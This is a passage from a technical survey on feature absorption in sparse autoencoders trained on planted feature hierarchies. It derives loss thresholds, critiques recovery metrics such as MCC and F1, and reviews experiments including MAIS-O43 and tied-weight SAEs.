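An SAE's encoder does not search for the cheapest coefficients on each input, so the absorbing dictionary is of use only if a single weighted sum per latent can operate it. The parent latent has to fire at 1 on $a$ and stay silent on $a + b$. The encoder row $a - b$ does this:

$$(a - b)\cdot a = 1, \qquad (a - b)\cdot(a + b) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The child latent needs the row $\sqrt{2}\,b$, which gives 0 on $a$ and $\sqrt{2}$ on $a + b$.

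Both latents now have an encoder that differs from their decoder. The parent latent's decoder adds $a$, but its encoder subtracts $b$. The child latent's encoder detects only $b$, but its decoder adds both directions. This mismatch explains why sharing weights between encoder and decoder removed absorption in the toy model. With shared weights, a parent latent with direction $a$ fires at 1 on every elephant, so the merged atom would add the parent direction a second time.

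### Partial absorption

Features in a real network presumably vary in strength, and absorption then becomes harder to see. Take an input with the parent at 1.2 and the child at 1.0. The child latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ and contributes $a + b$, and the parent latent supplies the rest:

$$(a - b)\cdot(1.2a + b) = 1.2 - 1.0 = 0.2$$

In this case of partial absorption, the reconstruction is exact, but the parent latent fires at 0.2 when the parent feature has strength 1.2. A test that checks only whether the latent fired would count this input as a success, even though the latent's value understates the parent's strength by a factor of six. If the parent's strength is 1.0 or lower, the latent does not fire.

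The L1 norm of the latents is 1.614 for the absorbing dictionary and 2.2 for the true one, so absorption still lowers it by 0.586. Absorption no longer lowers the L0 norm, because both dictionaries now use two latents. An SAE with an L0 penalty could still drop the parent latent, which would add a squared error of $(1.2 - 1.0)^2/2 = 0.02$ but lower the total loss when $\lambda$ is above 0.02. Variation in strength therefore protects against absorption more under an L0 penalty than under L1, at least when $\lambda$ is small.

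A parent weaker than its child causes trouble for both penalties. The input $0.8a + b$ would need the parent latent at an impossible −0.2. The SAE can avoid this with a smaller tilt. A child atom along $b + \delta a$ allows exact reconstruction whenever the parent is at least $\delta$ times as strong as the child, and it saves

$$1 + \delta - \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

in L1 cost per unit of child strength. In the MAIS-O43 generator, strengths lie between 1 and 2, so the parent always has at least half the child's strength. Setting $\delta = 0.5$ gives a saving of 0.38 without any reconstruction error (ignoring the overlap between directions). The incentive is about a third weaker than with equal strengths, and it is still there.

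### The two-feature theorem

For the simplest case, a nested pair of features, a theorem rules out any dictionary better than the few compared so far. It comes from the research agenda on superposition in MAIS (Math for AI Safety), Lionel Levine's collection of open problems. As Plascencia reports it, the globally optimal dictionary has one atom on the parent and one on the normalised joint direction. This is the absorbing dictionary, which the agenda calls a merge.

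The theorem assumes exact coding, meaning that each input gets the best possible coefficients for the given dictionary, without an encoder. It also concerns a population of inputs, so there is no sampling error.

Older theorems about dictionary learning do not apply to a nested pair of features. They show that the data determine the dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its atoms, when the codes are exactly sparse and the sets of active features are well spread (summarised in Levine, *Math for AI Safety*, 2026). A nested pair breaks the second condition because the child is never active without its parent. With constant strengths, both dictionaries fit the inputs $a$ and $a + b$ equally well, and the sparsity penalty favours the wrong one.

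Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for a whole forest. The two-feature result is a special case of a general problem that Levine lists as open. The problem is to determine when every minimiser recovers the true directions, and when it merges features that fire together, given the overlap between directions, the sparsity, the sample size and the correlations between firings.

### Collapse to the parent

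Absorption keeps the children and damages the parent latent. A dictionary can also do the opposite, keeping one direction for the whole family and dropping the children. Zhang and colleagues derive a threshold for this second outcome in *HiPACE*. In their hierarchical Bernoulli generator, an input with a set $S$ of $k$ active children is $x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$. They compare two ways of coding this input under an L0 penalty.

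With a dictionary of child atoms $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, the SAE uses $k$ latents and makes no error, at a cost of $\lambda k$. With only the parent atom $v$, it uses one latent with coefficient $k$. That leaves out $k$ perpendicular pieces, each of squared length $\alpha^2$, so the cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\lambda k = \lambda + \alpha^2 k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

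and above $\lambda_c$ the parent atom is cheaper. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and $k = 3$, the threshold is $0.75/2 = 0.375$.

The threshold falls as more children fire together, from 0.5 at $k = 2$ towards 0.25 for large $k$. There is no threshold at $k = 1$, because a single child atom makes no error and uses only one latent, as the parent atom does. In generators with exclusive siblings, such as SynthSAEBench-16k, no parent has two active children at once, so by this calculation the sparsity penalty does not favor collapsing a family, although a shortage of latents could still cause collapse.

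Zhang and colleagues call this collapse "absorption". In the usual sense of the word, the dictionary of child atoms is the absorbing one if the increments $r_i$ are the true features. The true dictionary $\{v, r_1, \dots, r_K\}$ would need $k + 1$ latents on every input with an active child, and its loss would always be $\lambda$ higher than that of the child atoms, so the L0 objective never selects it on these data. The objective favours absorption in the usual sense below $\lambda_c$ and collapse above it.

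A dictionary could also keep the parent atom and some of the increments. If it uses $m$ latents on an input, one for the parent and $m - 1$ for active increments, its error is $\alpha^2(k - m + 1)$. For $1 < m < k$, Zhang and colleagues show that this beats the parent atom alone only if $\lambda < \alpha^2$, and beats the child atoms only if

$$\lambda > \alpha^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{k - m}\right)$$

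No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so such a mixture is never the cheapest of the three.

These are still three chosen strategies, and it is not hard to find better ones. The best single atom for the family is the average of all $K$ child atoms, which leans slightly away from $v$. Its error is $\alpha^2 k(1 - k/K)$, always less than the $\alpha^2 k$ left by $v$ itself. With ten children it lowers the threshold in the worked example from 0.375 to about 0.26. The costs for $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and $k = 3$ are:

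| $\lambda$ | Three child atoms | Parent atom | Parent atom and one increment | Average of ten child atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.725 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.250 | 0.900 |
| 0.6 | 1.800 | 1.350 | 1.700 | 1.125 |

The average has a cosine of 0.99 with $v$, so an experimenter would call it a parent atom. The qualitative prediction of a collapse therefore still holds, but the exact value of $\lambda_c$ does not. Partial codes can also improve on the mixture. Two child atoms at 1.44 times their normal strength reconstruct three active children with an error of 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the parent atom and one increment.

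### Predicted shifts for other architectures

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must also reconstruct the input alone. Suppose this requirement fixes the first atom at $v$ and the later atoms are increments. The parent is then already in place, and the only remaining decision is whether to fire each increment, which costs $\lambda$ and removes an error of $\alpha^2$. The threshold becomes

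$$\lambda_c^{\text{Mat}} = \alpha^2$$

whatever the value of $k$. In the worked example it drops from 0.375 to 0.25, so a Matryoshka SAE should stop representing the children at a lower penalty than a flat one.

The result depends on the first atom pointing along $v$, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge requires an extra assumption. With one latent at the smallest level, the atom with the lowest error is again the average child. The average child points nearly along $v$ in large families but not in small, varied ones. With two children and $\alpha = 1$, its cosine with $v$ is 0.82.

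They also use a rougher argument to predict a threshold of $\lambda_c(1 - k/K)$ for archetypal SAEs, whose atoms must be weighted averages of training inputs. This is the same threshold as for the average atom above. They reason that no such average can be a pure child, so child coding has some error. This premise is doubtful in their own generator, because an input with exactly one active child is a pure child vector.

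### How well the threshold fits synthetic data

In the generator, $k$ varies from input to input. Zhang and colleagues used the most common value of $k$ among inputs with at least two active children to predict the $\lambda$ at which using the parent atom gives a lower training objective on half of those inputs. They tested this on 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 inputs each. The observed transition differed from the prediction by a median of 2.6 percent and a maximum of 5.3 percent.

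This is weaker support than it sounds. The check involves no training and only counts how often each of the two losses used to derive the formula is lower. It therefore confirms only that one typical $k$ can represent the whole distribution, and could not have shown that the average atom has a lower loss than both.

A second check used TopK SAEs trained on 16 of the combinations. TopK has no $\lambda$, so this check compared the predicted crossover with the budget at which the dictionary changed. The two agreed to within one latent in 12 cases. In the other four, which all had 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside increments, and the prediction was off by three latents.

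Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to mixed dictionaries. Their cost comparison does not quite explain why these dictionaries arise, because a mixture never has the lowest penalised cost. Under TopK's fixed budget, however, the SAE cannot code the children exactly when more are active than the budget allows, so it must use one of several approximations. The threshold gives the right direction for small families, but a theory of TopK for large families would have to start from the budget.

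### Three notions of absorption

Partly to reconcile their claims with earlier work, Zhang and colleagues separate three questions that researchers have asked under the name of absorption:

| Notion | Question | Does $\lambda_c$ predict the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Does the trained dictionary contain an atom along the parent? | Yes, if the choice is between the two pure strategies |
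| Per-sample firing | Does a child atom fire on an input with $k$ active children? | No, since a dictionary can contain an atom without using it on that input |
| Subset skipping | Does a latent fire on every member of its concept, or skip some? | No |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used "absorption" to mean subset skipping, as when a latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short". Reports that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption use the term in the same sense. Those reports and the prediction that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold for losing children could therefore both be true of the same SAE.

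The structural question in the table is whether a dictionary contains the parent atom, which is too broad because the theorem is about dictionaries that contain only the parent atom. The answer for $\{v, r_1, \dots, r_K\}$ would be "yes", even though that dictionary has lost nothing. A planted-tree test should record separately whether the parent atom is present and whether the children are.

Zhang and colleagues also link subset skipping to the dynamics of hedging under an L1 penalty. The two-feature calculation requires neither hedging nor an L1 penalty, because it has enough latents for every feature and the L0 penalty also favours the absorbing dictionary.

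### From the lowest loss to a trained SAE

An SAE may never reach the dictionary with the lowest loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats various SAE designs as one optimisation problem and proves that it is piecewise biconvex. As long as the same latents stay active, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. It is not convex in both together, so it can have partial minima, where changing the encoder or decoder alone does not lower the loss.

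The paper proves that hierarchical concepts lead to absorption patterns that are partial minima of this kind. Absorption can then persist even where it is not the global optimum, because repairing it requires changing the encoder and the decoder at once. In the two-feature case, restoring the parent latent on elephants without also removing $a$ from the child atom would count the parent twice. The paper also shows that a dictionary can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering the features, so minimizing that error alone would not change such a dictionary.

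Whether a single ReLU latent can represent a concept with a hole in it depends on the geometry of the inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and gives the exact condition. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept's inputs (the smallest convex region that contains them) does not touch the closed convex hull of all the other inputs.

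The condition allows both outcomes for the planted pair. A flat boundary can separate $\{a, a+b\}$ from 0, which gives the intended parent latent. It can also separate $a$ from $\{0, a+b\}$, because $a$ does not lie on the line segment between the other two, and this gives the parent latent with a hole. Since both are geometrically possible, the choice between them depends on the loss. In some hierarchies, ReLU latents cannot separate the rest of the parent from the child, even in combination, because inputs from the rest of the parent lie inside the convex hull of the child's inputs. A planted tree with a perpendicular direction for each child avoids this problem. Like the loss comparisons, these theorems show what an SAE could represent but don't determine what training finds.

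In experiments with larger planted dictionaries, Plascencia's trained SAEs contained no merged atoms by a strict definition, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Plascencia does not conclude that training missed the global minimum, because the two-feature theorem and the experiment have different objectives. The theorem allows the best coefficients for each input, while a trained SAE computes its coefficients with a fixed encoder. The number of features, the finite sample and the optimisation path also differ, and the experiment does not isolate which of these differences explains the absence of merged atoms.

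The encoder is a plausible cause. For a perpendicular pair, encoder rows $a - b$ and $\sqrt{2}\,b$ compute the right coefficients exactly. In the crowded MAIS-O43 generator without nesting, an encoder row that matches one feature's direction picks up interference of roughly 0.5 from the other active features, while the feature itself has a strength between 1 and 2. A single weighted sum cannot remove that interference on every input, so the encoder may be unable to compute the code that gives absorption a low loss in the theorem.

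## Scoring recovery of the planted tree

After training, the experimenter compares the learned atoms with the planted features. Some scores use only their directions, and others also use their firings. Absorption can leave both kinds of score high, so conclusions about a method depend on which scores a study reports.

### Comparing atoms with planted directions

For a small tree, a cosine heat map is enough. It has one row per planted feature and one column per atom, and each cell shows the cosine between the two. The map for a correct dictionary has a single bright cell in each row and column. If a child's atom also contains the parent's direction, its column has a second bright cell in the parent's row, and several such atoms form a horizontal streak. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al.) uses these streaks to identify absorption. With 4,096 atoms and 16,384 features, the map would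 have 67 million cells, so larger experiments need a summary number.

The most common one is the MCC. The letters stand for "mean correlation coefficient", although it averages cosines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair atoms with features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the largest total cosine, and then average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{paired}} |w_j^\top d_i|$$

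Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and each atom $w_j$ and planted direction $d_i$ has length 1. Because the pairing is one to one, only one of ten copies of the same root can be paired with that root. If there are fewer latents than features, the unpaired features don't lower the score, so a dictionary with just the 128 roots of SynthSAEBench-16k would score 1. MCC therefore measures how accurate the atoms are, not how much of the tree they cover. Measuring coverage would take a separate average for each level.

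Uniqueness checks for duplicate latents. Each latent is matched to its closest feature, and the score is the number of distinct features matched divided by the number of latents. A low score means that many latents have the same closest features, but a high score is weak evidence of recovery, because 4,096 random atoms would score about 0.88 if their closest features were spread evenly over the 16,384 features.

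### Comparing firings

The experimenter knows when each planted feature fires, so they can treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was present. Recall ($R$) is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent fired. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the average over latents. Accuracy would be useless for rare features, because if a feature is present on 0.1 percent of inputs, a latent that never fires is right 99.9 percent of the time.

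Absorption lowers the parent latent's recall, but so does a firing threshold that is too high. Two conditional rates tell these apart:

$$P(\text{parent latent fires} \mid \text{child fires}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{parent latent fires} \mid \text{parent fires alone})$$

If the recall is 0.7, a threshold that is too high could give about 0.7 for both rates, while complete absorption of a common child gives 0 and 1.

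The conditional rate counts any positive activation as a firing, so it misses partial absorption, which a comparison of average strengths would catch. It also gives a perfect score of 1 to a dictionary that has collapsed to the parent, because the parent latent fires on every input with a child.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, 2026) compute a similar rate between two latents, without planted labels, and call it activation implication. They measure soft absorption, their term for when a stronger child gradually suppresses the parent, by the rank correlation between the parent latent's activation and that of its most active child. On planted data, the correct value of this correlation depends on the generator. If parent and child strengths are independent, a perfect dictionary scores about 0 and an absorbing one scores below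 0. If the generator scales children by their parent's strength, as SynthSAEBench-16k does, a perfect dictionary scores above 0.

### Total absorption with respectable scores

In one example, a parent $a$ and child $b$ are perpendicular, both have strength 1, and the child is present in 30 percent of the parent's firings. The trained dictionary is $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$, and absorption is total because the parent latent never fires when the child is present.

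The first atom has cosine 1 with $a$ and 0 with $b$. The joint atom has cosine 0.707 with each. The best one-to-one pairing matches the joint atom to the child, so

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.707}{2} = 0.854$$

The parent latent fires only when the parent is present, so its precision is 1. It misses 30 percent of the parent's firings, so its recall is 0.7 and its F1 is $1.4/1.7 = 0.82$.

The joint latent fires exactly when the child does. Whether it gets credit for this depends on a tie, because its atom is equally close to both features. Matched to the child, it has an F1 of 1. Matched to the parent, it has a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. In a trained SAE, a tiny tilt of the atom would decide:

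| Score | True dictionary | Absorbing, joint atom matched to child | Absorbing, joint atom matched to parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Uniqueness | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 of the parent latent | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mean F1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Parent latent's firing rate given the child | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SynthSAEBench matches each latent to its closest feature independently when it computes F1, so this ambiguity can affect its results. Computing F1 with the one-to-one pairing from the MCC would remove the ambiguity here, because the parent is already paired with another latent.

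The rarer a child is, the less its absorption lowers the parent latent's F1. If the child is present in only 5 percent of the parent's firings, total absorption leaves the parent latent with an F1 of 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the same average F1 from linear probes trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features. A parent latent can therefore score as well as a supervised probe even if it never fires when one of its children is present.

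### Why low reconstruction error does not certify recovery

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs its inputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

In this formula $a$ is the whole activation. The absorbing dictionary scores a perfect 1, and so can dictionaries unrelated to the planted features. For example, in 64 dimensions, an SAE whose 128 atoms are any 64 perpendicular directions and their negatives can reconstruct every activation exactly by using one atom from each opposite pair.

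Such a code uses up to 64 latents per input, so comparing its L0 with the true number of active features would detect it. Plascencia found a similar mismatch in SAEs with almost no reconstruction error, whose codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the planted ones. But a matching L0 doesn't prove recovery. In the example above, absorption lowers the L0 from 1.3 to 1 per parent firing, but other faults in the same SAE could activate extra latents and bring the total back up.

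A dictionary can reconstruct activations worse than another without having worse features. One with exactly 4,096 of the 16,384 SynthSAEBench features misses the variance from the rest. A trained SAE of the same width could reconstruct better by mixing features together, as in hedging.

### Recovery, merge and split in MAIS-O43

The open problem MAIS-O43 replaces averages with yes-or-no outcomes. Plascencia defines them using $S_{ji} = \langle \psi_j, v_i \rangle$, the cosine between atom $\psi_j$ and planted feature $v_i$. Unlike MCC, this keeps the sign, so an atom that points opposite to a feature doesn't count as recovering it. An atom is "live" if it activates above $10^{-8}$ on at least one evaluation input.

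- **Recovery:** every one of the 256 features has its own atom with $S_{ji} \ge 0.95$.
- **Merge:** some live atom $u$ is within 0.05 of a combination $\alpha v_i + \beta v_k$ of two features, with $\alpha, \beta \ge 0.1$, while its cosine with each of the two is at most 0.9.
- **Split:** at least two live atoms have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same feature.

"Split" here means duplication, not feature splitting in the usual sense.

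The joint atom $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ counts as a merge, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.707$ and no residual. A partly tilted child atom along $b + \delta a$ counts as a recovered child up to $\delta = 0.33$, as a merge from $\delta = 0.48$, and as neither in between. Under this generator's strengths, the error-free tilt is $\delta = 0.5$, which would only just count as a merge.

The test for merged atoms is also much stricter than the test for recovered ones. An atom with a cosine of 0.95 counts as recovered even though it has a component of length 0.31 perpendicular to its feature, while a merged atom can have a component of at most 0.05 outside the plane of its two features. An atom that mixes a parent and two of its children in equal parts therefore fails the merge test, as does a two-feature mixture with a little noise from the other 254 features. Plascencia's finding of no merges rules out only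 nearly pure two-feature mixtures.

All three definitions depend only on atom directions, apart from requiring that an atom be live. A dictionary could achieve full recovery even if its latents fire on the wrong inputs, so a complete evaluation would also need F1 or the conditional firing rate.

Plascencia tested the scoring code on nine deliberately awkward cases. Some had a correct pairing that a greedy search would miss. For example, if atom A is close to features 1 and 2 but atom B is close only to feature 1, matching A to feature 1 leaves feature 2 unmatched. Other cases were exactly at the thresholds, and one was the absorbing optimum of the two-feature theorem.

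### Errors on the correlation matrix

Costa and colleagues wanted to know whether a dictionary reproduces the geometry of the tree. They report a Flat MSE, the deviation from the planted correlations within a level, and a Hierarchical MSE, which measures unwanted correlations across levels. If $G_{ij}$ is the cosine between the atoms matched to features $i$ and $j$, and $G^*_{ij}$ is the cosine between the features themselves, one way to write these is

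$$\text{Flat} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell(i) = \ell(j)} (G_{ij} - G^*_{ij})^2, \qquad \text{Hierarchical} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell(i) \ne \ell(j)} G_{ij}^2$$

where $\ell(i)$ is the level of feature $i$ and the flat average leaves out $i = j$. The planted cosine across levels is zero, so it drops out of the second formula.

Absorption raises the hierarchical error, but the increase is small because the error is averaged over all pairs of features from different levels. The 20-feature tree has 11 top-level features and 9 children, which makes 99 such pairs. If all nine children were fully absorbed as equal mixtures, nine of these pairs would have a squared cosine of 0.5 and the error would be 0.045.

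Absorption affects the flat error too. If the planted directions of two siblings have cosine $\rho$, their joint atoms have cosine $(1+\rho)/2$, because both atoms contain the parent. The squared error in the cosine is 0.25 when $\rho = 0$ and 0.04 when $\rho = 0.6$. A flat SAE would therefore seem to represent siblings better as their planted similarity rises, even if absorption stayed complete.

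Both formulas compare atoms only with each other. When all 20 planted directions are perpendicular, any 20 perpendicular atoms give zero error on both, even if none matches a feature. Interpreting the errors therefore also requires the heat map of atoms against planted features.

### Controls that give the scores a scale

An MCC of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect dictionary and a useless one would score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes both as baselines. Its perfect oracle uses the first 4,096 planted directions as its decoder and returns their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are 1. A metric that ranks this oracle below trained SAEs must be measuring something other than recovery.

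The baseline is the score of a random dictionary, which depends on the dimension. In the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench-16k, random atoms would have an MCC of roughly 0.15. For MAIS-O43, which has 64 dimensions, Plascencia reports the median over features of the best cosine with any atom, and 256 random atoms would score about 0.34 on this metric. The trained SAEs' averages of 0.47 to 0.73 are better than chance, but by less than they would be if the baseline were zero. For F1, the random SAE should also have a threshold that gives it the same L0 as the trained one, since the firing rate affects precision and recall.

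Another control shuffles the decoder directions of a trained SAE among its latents, so every latent still fires on the same inputs but adds the wrong direction. MCC and uniqueness stay the same because the set of directions has not changed. Scores that use only the encoder's output also stay the same. Reconstruction gets much worse, and so does F1 when latents are matched to features by their decoder directions. This control therefore shows which scores depend on whether a latent's firing and its direction belong to the same feature.

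Repeated training runs show how much a result depends on chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use five seeds per setting, Costa and colleagues report the median of ten runs, and Plascencia uses 20 runs per setting. The median of ten runs can look good even if four of them fail. Even 20 failures in 20 runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Plascencia's 20 runs also share one planted dictionary and one dataset, so they test sensitivity to the SAE's starting weights but not to the random draw of features.

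Comparison with a generator that has no tree shows how much of the failure the hierarchy causes. In MAIS-O43 this is the setting $\gamma = 0$, where recovery was already poor, so nesting cannot be the main reason for the poor recovery. The 5,504 features outside the trees of SynthSAEBench-16k are a weak substitute for this control because they are the rarest in the benchmark. None is among the 4,096 most frequent features, which an SAE of the recommended width would be expected to learn.

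### Scoring the edges

None of these scores measures whether a method identifies each feature's parent. Plascencia, Costa and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know every edge of their planted trees but do not report how many edges a dictionary recovers. No other planted-tree study seems to report this either.

The closest attempts either have no planted tree or do not score its recovery. *Nested Dictionary Learning for Hierarchical Organization of Imagery and Text* (2012) inferred the depth and width of a known tree from simulated data and showed the inferred tree beside the true one, with branches rearranged to match. That test did not involve dictionary learning. On real networks, *Tree SAE* (2026) accepts a candidate pair if both decoder directions are among the five most correlated with a probe for the child concept. Peng and colleagues count adjacent categories in labelled hierarchies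 that pass an F1 of 0.6 on held-out data. This shows that the dictionary can detect the categories, but not that it links them.

Recovery of a planted tree would be easy to score directly. One could propose an edge whenever one latent almost always fires alongside another, remove links that skip a generation, match the latents to planted features, and compute the precision and recall of the proposed edges against the true ones. In the worked example, the true dictionary would recover its edge, but the absorbing dictionary would not because its two latents never fire together.

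If the rule for proposing edges relied on similar decoder directions instead, the result would reverse and the score would reward absorption. The rule would find the edge in the absorbing dictionary, whose atoms have a cosine of 0.707, but miss it in the true dictionary, whose atoms are perpendicular.

An edge score would also need a chance level. Zhang and colleagues measure parent–child structure in SAEs for Pythia-160m using word families from the lexical database WordNet, and their control is suitable here. They replace each family's children with children from other families, keep the family size the same where possible, and repeat this 500 times. With a planted tree, the experimenter could also match the substitutes by firing rate, which would prevent features from passing as parents merely because they fire often.

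## Training flat sparse autoencoders on planted trees

Flat SAEs trained on planted data with a handful of features absorb parents much as the loss comparison predicts. In the larger MAIS-O43 experiment, they learn neither the true features nor the merged atoms. The two experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has isolated what causes the different results, but existing results rule out some possible causes.

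### Absorption in the four-feature model

Chanin and colleagues gave an L1 SAE four latents, one per feature, and trained it on 100 million activations. The parent fired on 25 percent of inputs and the other three features on 5 percent each. While all four features were independent, each latent's encoder row and decoder direction lined up with the same feature. Once the child fired only alongside its parent, the latents for that pair changed:

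| Latent | Encoder detects | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | Parent without child | Parent |
| Child latent | Child | Parent + child |

When the parent feature fired alone, the parent latent fired at 0.99. When both features fired, the parent latent was silent and the child latent fired at 1.42, close to the $\sqrt{2}$ expected from a merged atom of length 1.

Chanin and colleagues then let the parent's strength vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1:

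| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child atom along $b + 0.78a$. Its coefficient should be $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$, and the parent latent should supply only the part of the parent's strength above 0.78, which is 0.22, 0.12 and 0 in turn. The parent's strength falls below 0.78 only about once in 70 firings, so the parent latent's recall would stay close to 1, even though the latent fires at a fifth of the right strength on a typical input with the child.

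The effect was milder when the hierarchy had exceptions. When 5 percent of the child's firings happened without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. The child latent fired at 1.05 with the parent and 0.95 without it. The same calculation as before implies that the child atom contained about a third of the parent direction.

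In a separate run with the penalty at 0.02, absorption was complete. The parent latent did not fire on joint inputs, and the child latent fired at 1.40 with the parent and 0.70 without it. The child latent's encoder row also responded to the parent, which the experimenters could not explain. This may be because an atom that merges parent and child fits the joint input best at an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and the lone child best at $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the latent has to fire twice as strongly when the parent is present. Its encoder can do that only by also detecting the parent, with a negative bias to keep the latent from firing when the parent is alone.

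This run showed more absorption than the loss comparison predicts. With 5 percent exceptions, full absorption should give a lower loss than the true dictionary only when the penalty is above about 0.045. Perhaps the SAE settled in a partial minimum. The training code might also weight the loss terms or sample the exceptions differently from the calculation.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ on 12 perpendicular features. Ten fired independently, each at a rate of 0.15. The other two were a parent, which fired at a rate of 0.4, and its child, which fired on 60 percent of the parent's firings. The SAE clearly absorbed the parent. An input has 2.14 active features on average, slightly above the budget of 2, while an absorbing dictionary needs only 1.90 latents. The result therefore supports the prediction for tight budgets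 but doesn't show what BatchTopK would do with a larger one.

### Tied weights and broken latents

Tied SAEs, which use the transpose of their decoder as their encoder, avoided absorption in the four-feature model. They also recovered all ten features in the nine-dimensional variant, though the reconstruction error was no longer zero. But tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B had latents that looked absorbed. A follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, offers an explanation based on the number of latents.

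Spare latents did not harm a tied SAE. When given eight latents for four independent features, it used four and the other four died. An untied SAE in the same test duplicated one feature and used another latent for a pair of features that fired together only by chance. When both features were present, this latent fired in place of their individual latents. Independence no longer prevents merging when there are spare latents, because the SAE can add a latent for the pair and still keep one for each feature.

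Having too few latents also causes problems for tied SAEs. One experiment used SAEs with five latents and 20 planted, perpendicular features. From feature 0 to feature 19, strength fell and firing rate rose. Features 4 to 8 contributed most to the activations' average squared length, and when the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs found exactly these five.

The experimenters then made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7. The tied SAE hedged by mixing part of feature 12, which had no latent of its own, into the latents for 5 and 7. Each of these latents also included a negative amount of the other child, probably because this kept the SAE from adding feature 12 twice when both fired. A penalty on overlapping atoms would not help, because the mixed atoms were already perpendicular to each other. When feature 6, the largest contributor, was the parent instead, the SAE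 used two latents for mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7 and the remaining one for feature 3.

In a tied SAE, mixing shows up in the histogram of a latent's activations. If a latent matches one feature of fixed strength, its histogram has a single peak. The histogram of the mixed latent for feature 7 had four peaks, because the latent fired strongly on feature 7 and weakly on feature 12 alone, and the presence of feature 5 shifted both values.

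The proposed remedy sets each latent's threshold at 0.7 times its recent maximum. On inputs where the latent is below its threshold, an extra loss term penalises the squared cosine between the input and the latent's atom. Training phases this term in after 50 million samples. The remedy restored all five features when feature 12 was the parent. When feature 6 was the parent, all five latents matched true features, but none matched feature 6.

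The experimenters struggled to make the remedy work on language models. They suspect that the peaks overlap there and doubt that the highest peak always belongs to the feature a latent should represent. Varying feature strengths would blur the peaks in planted data too, as in MAIS-O43, where a feature can be twice as strong on one input as on another.

Even an SAE with a single latent mixed the parent with both of its children, with or without tied weights. The parent fired at a rate of 0.3, and each child fired on 40 percent of the parent's firings. At these rates, the best single direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the parent.

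### MAIS-O43: neither recovery nor merging

Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the 256 features in 64 dimensions. The protocol calls for 200,000 updates, each using the gradient over all 262,144 training inputs. Because this is slow, Plascencia ran it for ten of the 165 settings, with 20 starting points each. The table gives averages over those 20 runs, with the numbers of active latents and features worked out from the reported densities:

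| Pairs nested | $\lambda$ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features with an atom above 0.90 | Active latents | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.580 | 0.0 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.589 | 0.0 | 123 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 75 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 78 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 115 | 6.1 |
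| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 122 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.538 | 0.1 | 120 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.473 | 0.2 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 120 | 6.1 |

None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merged atom. Across all runs, the SAEs matched planted features in only 215 of 51,200 possible cases. Yet the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the activations' average squared length. In every setting, more latents fired on an average input than the activations have dimensions, which is enough for close reconstruction without the true features. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

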